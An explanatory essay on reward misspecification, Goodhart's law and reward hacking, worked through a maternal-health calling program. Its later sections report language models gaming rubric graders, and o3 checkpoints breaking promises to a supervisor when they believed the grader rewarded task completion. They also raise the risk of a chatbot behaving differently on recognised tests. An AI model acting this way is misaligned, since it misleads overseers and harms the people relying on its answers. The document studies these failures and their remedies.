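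Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, though the true distance is zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, wrong target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the correct reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but 0.90 on its own would have been misleading.

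STARC requires knowledge or samples of how the environment responds to actions. That requirement is reasonable for ARMMAN because the effect of a wrong reward depends on what calls can change. If calls had no effect on anyone, people would listen the same amount whichever reward was used. The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy | A simulator and a way to score results | Confuses a bad reward with failed training |
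| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A ranking of trajectories | Depends on which trajectories people compare |
| EPIC | A reference reward and a set of transitions | May include impossible transitions, and the bound is loose |
| STARC | A reference reward and a model or simulator of the environment | Hard to estimate in large environments |

For ARMMAN, the coefficient is the most practical of these, mainly because staff can provide the ranking it needs. Training a few policies would still be worthwhile. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided training because it took too much computation in their simulators, and they argue that the coefficient takes into account the whole ranking instead of only the best outcome. But their 500 trajectories all came from policies trained on the reference reward, and a policy trained on a draft may behave in ways that none of those trajectories include.

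### When there is no reference reward

Outside an experiment, nobody has the right formula, so ARMMAN has to rely on people's judgments about particular outcomes.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether such judgments help people choose a reward. Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the small game about hunger and thirst. Their choice trained the better agent in 65% of cases when they saw only the formulas, and in 93% when they also saw each formula's coefficient. This shows that the coefficient is easy to use, but not that it captures an expert's intent, because the "expert" ranking behind it came from the same measure that determined which agent was better.

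Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used real judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos of a simulated lunar lander, and 11 other practitioners then tuned a reward with eight weights. The resulting agents landed on the pad 63% of the time on average for the six practitioners who saw the coefficient, and 20% for the five who didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The second group's figures are what would result if one person's agent always succeeded and the other four always failed. Practitioners in both groups needed more than 40 adjustments on average.

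The coefficient is also imprecise when it is based on few comparisons. If a draft agrees with staff on 12 of 15 pairs, its coefficient is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the true agreement runs from about 52% to 96%, so the coefficient could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.91. Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200 in the hunger game, but 12 trajectories contain 66 pairs. Staff should also compare seasons that they didn't use to set the weights, because otherwise they are checking the formula against the answers that produced it.

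Gleave and colleagues suggest two other ways to manage without the true reward. The first is to compare many candidates and trust the largest group of similar ones, since several methods arrived at the same result. This is risky with language models, which often make the same mistakes. The second is to build one good substitute for the true reward and compare all later drafts with it. Distances such as EPIC obey the triangle inequality, so

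$$D(\text{draft}, \text{intent}) \le D(\text{draft}, \text{substitute}) + D(\text{substitute}, \text{intent})$$

If the substitute is within 0.10 of the intent and the draft is within 0.05 of the substitute, the draft is within 0.15 of the intent. ARMMAN could spend months on the substitute and then check new drafts in minutes. But the 0.10 is an estimate that depends on staff judgments.

### What makes a measure valid

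Psychologists disagree about what all this evidence is supposed to establish. Their disagreement matters in practice when a request is about women without their own phones, but the draft favors women who can't read and scores 0.9 because the two groups overlap.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relationships with other constructs and with things people can observe. Researchers test a measure by checking whether it shows the relationships the theory predicts. ARMMAN would write down what it expects of women without phones, for example that they miss more evening messages and that someone else often answers. But women who can't read may fit many of the same predictions. ARMMAN would need predictions that separate the two groups, and the theory may not be detailed enough to supply them.

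Samuel Messick, who named the two ways a test's content can go wrong, wanted a single overall judgment of validity. Fabris and colleagues summarize this as judging, from both evidence and theory, whether a measure is adequate and appropriate. Messick included the consequences of using a measure in that judgment, and asked whether any bad ones came from something the measure left out or wrongly included. Under the draft, women who can read but have no phone get fewer calls because of a feature that has nothing to do with the request, so on Messick's view this harm would count against the draft's validity.

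Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a much narrower definition in 2004. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results, so correlation isn't enough. The draft fails this definition because giving a woman a phone wouldn't change her value. Changing the phone owner in a record applies the same idea, although ARMMAN would also have to check that the record changes when the owner does.

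The causal definition fits poverty less well. If poverty consists of low income, debts and many dependents, it can't also cause them. ARMMAN could still test whether each recorded component responds to changes in the real one. Whether those components make a woman deserve a call is an ethical question, which on this view is separate from validity.

Michael Kane starts from the intended use. The people who rely on a measure should state every step between the number and the decision, then test the most doubtful steps. For the phone request, the argument might go as follows:

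- The record of who owns the phone is correct and up to date.
- The formula gives extra value to women without their own phones.
- A policy trained on it increases their listening.
- The same will be true in the next district.

The draft's score of 0.9 supports the third claim for the simulated women. It doesn't support the second, which is false for this draft, or the fourth, which depends on how literacy and phone ownership are related elsewhere. Under Kane's approach, ARMMAN could use the draft for a short pilot among similar women, as long as staff knew why it worked. Borsboom and his colleagues would reply that the draft may be useful there but still doesn't measure phone ownership.

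For a reward function, Kane's approach seems the most useful starting point, since the formula exists to direct decisions and ARMMAN can't test everything. Its weakness is that the people who write the argument may leave out the step that fails. The causal test is a good safeguard because it takes little work and doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a particular substitute. Staff can change one fact in a woman's record and check whether the value the function assigns her changes when, and only when, it should.

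## What optimization does to a proxy

Changing one fact in a woman's record tests a formula on ordinary women. Training then pushes a policy toward the highest total reward it can reach, and the cases that produce that reward may be far from ordinary. A reward can therefore pass every validity test before training and still mislead once a system learns to raise it.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose ARMMAN has 100 candidate policies. Each has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is the error. As in the true-score model, V and X are unrelated, and here both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across all the policies, scores correlate with true values at 0.71, which would pass many validity tests.

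ARMMAN picks the policy with the highest score, which averages about 3.55, but that policy's true value averages only about 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 100 draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so its score is about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of any score on average.

Choosing the highest-scoring policy still helps, because an average policy has a true value of 0. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's true value keeps rising, although its score overstates that value by more. This pattern changes if the error is occasionally very large. Suppose a logging fault affects one policy in 1,000 and adds at least 10 to its score. If the chance that a fault adds more than x is 10/x, half of the faults add more than 20 and one in 100 adds more than 1,000.

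| Candidate policies | Winner's score, no faults | Winner's true value, no faults | Winner's true value, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.0 |

Among 10,000 policies, about ten have the fault, and the one with the largest fault usually ranks first, whatever its true value. ARMMAN could easily miss the fault beforehand, because if staff checked 200 policies at random, there would be an 82% chance that none had it.

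The faults make the error *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result in the last column is typical. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to the average. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

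Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard for language models, in which developers subtract from the reward a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Suppose the original model gives an answer wrongly scored at 10,000 once in a million replies, and training raises that to once in 1,000. The average reward rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence, with almost no gain in true value.

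Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. When they searched for high-scoring nonsense, the best they found would have added about 0.02 to the average reward at a divergence of 13.35. A reward with a fixed maximum also rules out the catastrophic case. ARMMAN's weekly reward can't exceed 1 per mother and a rubric score can't exceed 100%, so neither has a heavy tail. They can still fail in other ways, especially because the guarantee for light tails assumes that error and value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true in practice.

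Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

points of true value. In the first example this is 1/2. The fraction is the same for ordinary and extreme scores, so a test on ordinary policies would reveal a bad one. They call this case *benign* when value varies more than error. Among the very top scores, the score no longer indicates which policy is better, but all of them are good.

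Their second case is much worse. The error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is lowest, as it might if phones left off the hook counted as listening. Selecting for high scores then drives the true value to its minimum instead of its average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a *strong* Goodhart effect, which distinguishes harmful optimization from useless optimization. In this case, a somewhat thinner tail even makes the true value fall faster. Tail thickness alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a proxy is safe, and some knowledge of where the errors occur is also needed.

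### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, one of which is selection on a noisy score.

| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its error | ARMMAN keeps the best of 100 call schedules after a short pilot, and the winner was partly lucky |
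| Extremal | At extreme values, the proxy and the goal no longer have their usual relationship | A longer gap to the car ahead is usually safer, but a car trained to maximize the gap crawls along a highway |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its connection to the goal | ARMMAN has phones answer automatically, so the system records 30 seconds of listening in an empty room |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Health workers paid by the listening rate ask women to leave the phone off the hook |

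These effects need different remedies. A longer pilot would reduce the luck in the first example but wouldn't help with the empty room. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. The other effects depend on what the system or the people around it can do, so a test on past data can't rule them out.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Two earlier experiments showed that optimizing an imperfect reward can work against the intended goal. In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote faulty rewards for nine simulated settings, and the trained agents exploited them in five. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a language model on reward models that imitated a "gold" reward. The gold score rose and then fell. The fall was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more data.

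In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain the law geometrically. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the drafted reward until the policy reaches a face. After that, the policy can only move along the face, which may lower the true reward.

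In a simplified example, calls add x weeks of listening among the poorest mothers and y weeks among others. ARMMAN can make ten calls. Adding a week takes two calls among the poorest and one call among the others, so 2x + y can't exceed 10. Staff want a week among the poorest to count one and a half times as much as a week among the others, so the true reward is 1.5x + y, but the drafted reward is 3x + y.

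| Stage of training | x | y | Useful calls | Drafted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All calls useful | 4 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| End of training | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |

At first the policy wastes seven calls, and using them raises both rewards. Once every call is in use, the policy can raise the drafted reward only by taking two calls from other women to add one week among the poorest, which raises the drafted reward by 1 but lowers the true reward by 0.5. The weights were wrong from the start, but the mistake did no visible harm until the policy stopped wasting calls.

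Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy reward makes the true reward rise and then fall, using small artificial environments with random rewards. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The figure depends on the environments they chose, but it suggests that a wrong reward often does no damage of this kind.

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the drafted and true rewards. Training stops when the drafted reward's gain per unit of distance falls below

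$$\sin\theta \times \lVert R_{\text{drafted}} \rVert$$

In the example, the angle is about 15° and the drafted reward has length √10, so the threshold is 0.83. The gain per unit is 3.16 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, which is below the threshold, so training stops after the first stretch, at a true reward of 8. A designer who was sure the angle was at most 5° would set the threshold at 0.28 and continue along the second stretch, and the true reward would fall to 7.5.

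With a correct limit, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule also doesn't correct the direction of training. In the example, the best plan is to spend every call on the other women, which earns 10.

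### When a proxy can't be exploited

A designer might want a reward that is simpler than the true one but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call two reward functions *unhackable* if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Suppose a person wants a robot to clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and values each room equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all.

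The second reward becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on average. But the person values the first at 1 and the second at 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

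Finite lists of policies are less restrictive. The original theorem, with a small correction from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), implies that almost any finite list allows some useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. ARMMAN could therefore train five policies and let staff choose among them, though it would still have to check that its own reward ranks those five acceptably.

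"Hackable" is also a very strict standard, since a proxy counts as hackable if a bad change exists, even if training never finds it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical standard. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some existing policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy worse than the existing one. By this standard, the policy in the calling example wasn't hacking, because it ended at 7.5, below its peak of 8 but far above its starting value of 2.5.

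### Higher scores and worse answers

Recent experiments with rubrics found larger losses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. During training, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers. Three leading models that took no part in training then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

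At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three outside graders rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak training grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak grader's mistakes were mostly simple, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

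The rubrics' flaws remained even with a better grader. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria covering errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers find it much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong.

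*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up rubric points. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored the results both with rubrics like those used in training and with physician-written criteria that the model had never trained on.

| Reward used in training | Score on training-style rubrics | Score on physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
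| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all required | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on a sum of points answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers could see the incentive before any training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The same problem arises when a rubric lets extra details make up for failing to tell a woman with signs of preeclampsia to go to a hospital.

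Changing only how the points were combined recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding them was part of the cause. Addition can't be the whole cause, because every trained model in the table stayed well below 54.1. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so doctors might disagree with some scores. The untrained model's short, cautious answers may also suit those criteria unusually well. The loss didn't appear in writing tasks, where the comparable score rose by 16 points after training on added points.

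Other experiments track the damage during training. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubric scores into dimensions and found that some fell steadily while the total rose. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that gained credit by stating in its answers that they were correct. After 600 training steps in one run, the rubric gave full marks to all eight answers for 41.2% of the questions, so it could no longer distinguish among those answers.

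### Systems that reason about their grader

A system can exploit a reward without representing it. ARMMAN's calling policy, for example, just repeats choices that scored well. A language model can also reason about who is grading it and what that grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

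Such a model is hard to recognize, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what the developer wanted. The first copy was trained on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

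They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty evidently depended much more than the earlier version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

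The invented documents may have had effects of their own, since both sets made the early version keep its promise more often than before. But the researchers found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader more on average across 14 tests, though the strength of the trend varied. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

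For ARMMAN, the risk would come from a chatbot that answers mothers' questions. A reward-seeking chatbot might advise a woman to go to a hospital only when it expects a grader to check for that advice. More training on the same kind of question might not help, because the chatbot would already be getting full marks.

### Stopping early

Limited optimization is the simplest remedy. It works only if the early gains are real and someone can tell when they end. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which ARMMAN could only estimate. A KL penalty depends on the proxy's errors staying small near the original model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty protected the score on physicians' criteria only by nearly stopping the learning. Without a penalty, most of the damage came early. In a repeat of the experiment, the score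 fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside grader. The method has the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measures how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the outside graders' scores, while the training grader's score kept rising until about the end. But the signal tracks quality as the rubric defines it, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

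### Testing the case for varied proxies

Shi and Knox suggest a different remedy for exploitable proxies, which is to vary them until a system can exploit them all at once only by doing something close to what the designers want. They report no test of this remedy, but the example of 100 policies provides one.

If ARMMAN averages four proxies with independent errors, the winner's expected true value rises from 1.77 to 2.24, out of a possible 2.51. If the proxies share half of their error variance, it rises only to 1.97, and adding more such proxies could never raise it above 2.05. So averaging helps to the extent that their errors have different causes.

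How the proxies are combined also matters. Suppose each of the four has its own rare logging fault. Averaging them gives a policy four chances at a huge score, so with enough candidates the winner will again be one that benefits from a fault. If ARMMAN instead used the *lowest* of the four scores, a policy would need all four faults to benefit, which would happen to about one in a trillion if the faults were independent. Rubrics, which are long lists of varied proxies, test this in practice. Adding up the rubric items let the model exploit them together, and requiring groups of items to be met jointly reduced the damage.

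Neither method helps with something that none of the proxies measure. A car trained on peak acceleration and passenger satisfaction, two of Shi and Knox's proxies, could still hit a pedestrian at low speed.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and the grader measures only some of them. Under their assumptions, the system puts at most as much effort into each unmeasured quality as the designer would want, and normally less. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, but their model assumes that effort spent on one quality doesn't improve another. In practice, the same effort can improve two qualities, as when a mother who listens longer also hears more of the advice. The proof also compares the system's effort only with the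 designer's ideal, so it doesn't imply that unmeasured qualities will fall below their starting levels.

Two new methods build variety into training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it riskier for the model to rely on any one criterion but can't supply a criterion the rubric lacks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible rewards, assuming that each correlates well enough with the true one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, which addresses omissions more directly if someone can find them.

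### Keeping a measure out of training

ARMMAN could also keep one measure out of training, such as a survey of whether mothers take their supplements. If the survey's error is independent of the reward's error, the winner among the 100 policies will score about 1.77 on the survey, which is correct on average. If the two share half of their error variance, the winner will score about 2.66, which is still too high. A held-out measure therefore works best when it comes from a different source than the reward, and another count of listening from the same phone logs would be a poor choice.

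The survey also stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose between policies. If ARMMAN trains 100 policies and keeps the one with the best survey result, the survey becomes a target too. One solution is to use part of the survey data to choose a policy and save the rest for a final check.

The last remedy is to repeat the validity tests on what the trained system does. In the example with logging faults, a random check of 200 policies would probably miss the problem, but a close look at the winning policy would reveal it almost at once. Anyone who read the 11,000-character reply about the baby's fever would notice something wrong, though it might take a doctor to find a false statement in the middle of it. The tests should be repeated after each repair, because further training may expose another weakness.

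These checks are reliable only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. That is a reasonable assumption for the calling policy, which cannot detect whether it is being checked. A reward-seeking chatbot might recognize staged test questions, so ARMMAN should also review a random sample of real conversations, with the mothers' consent.
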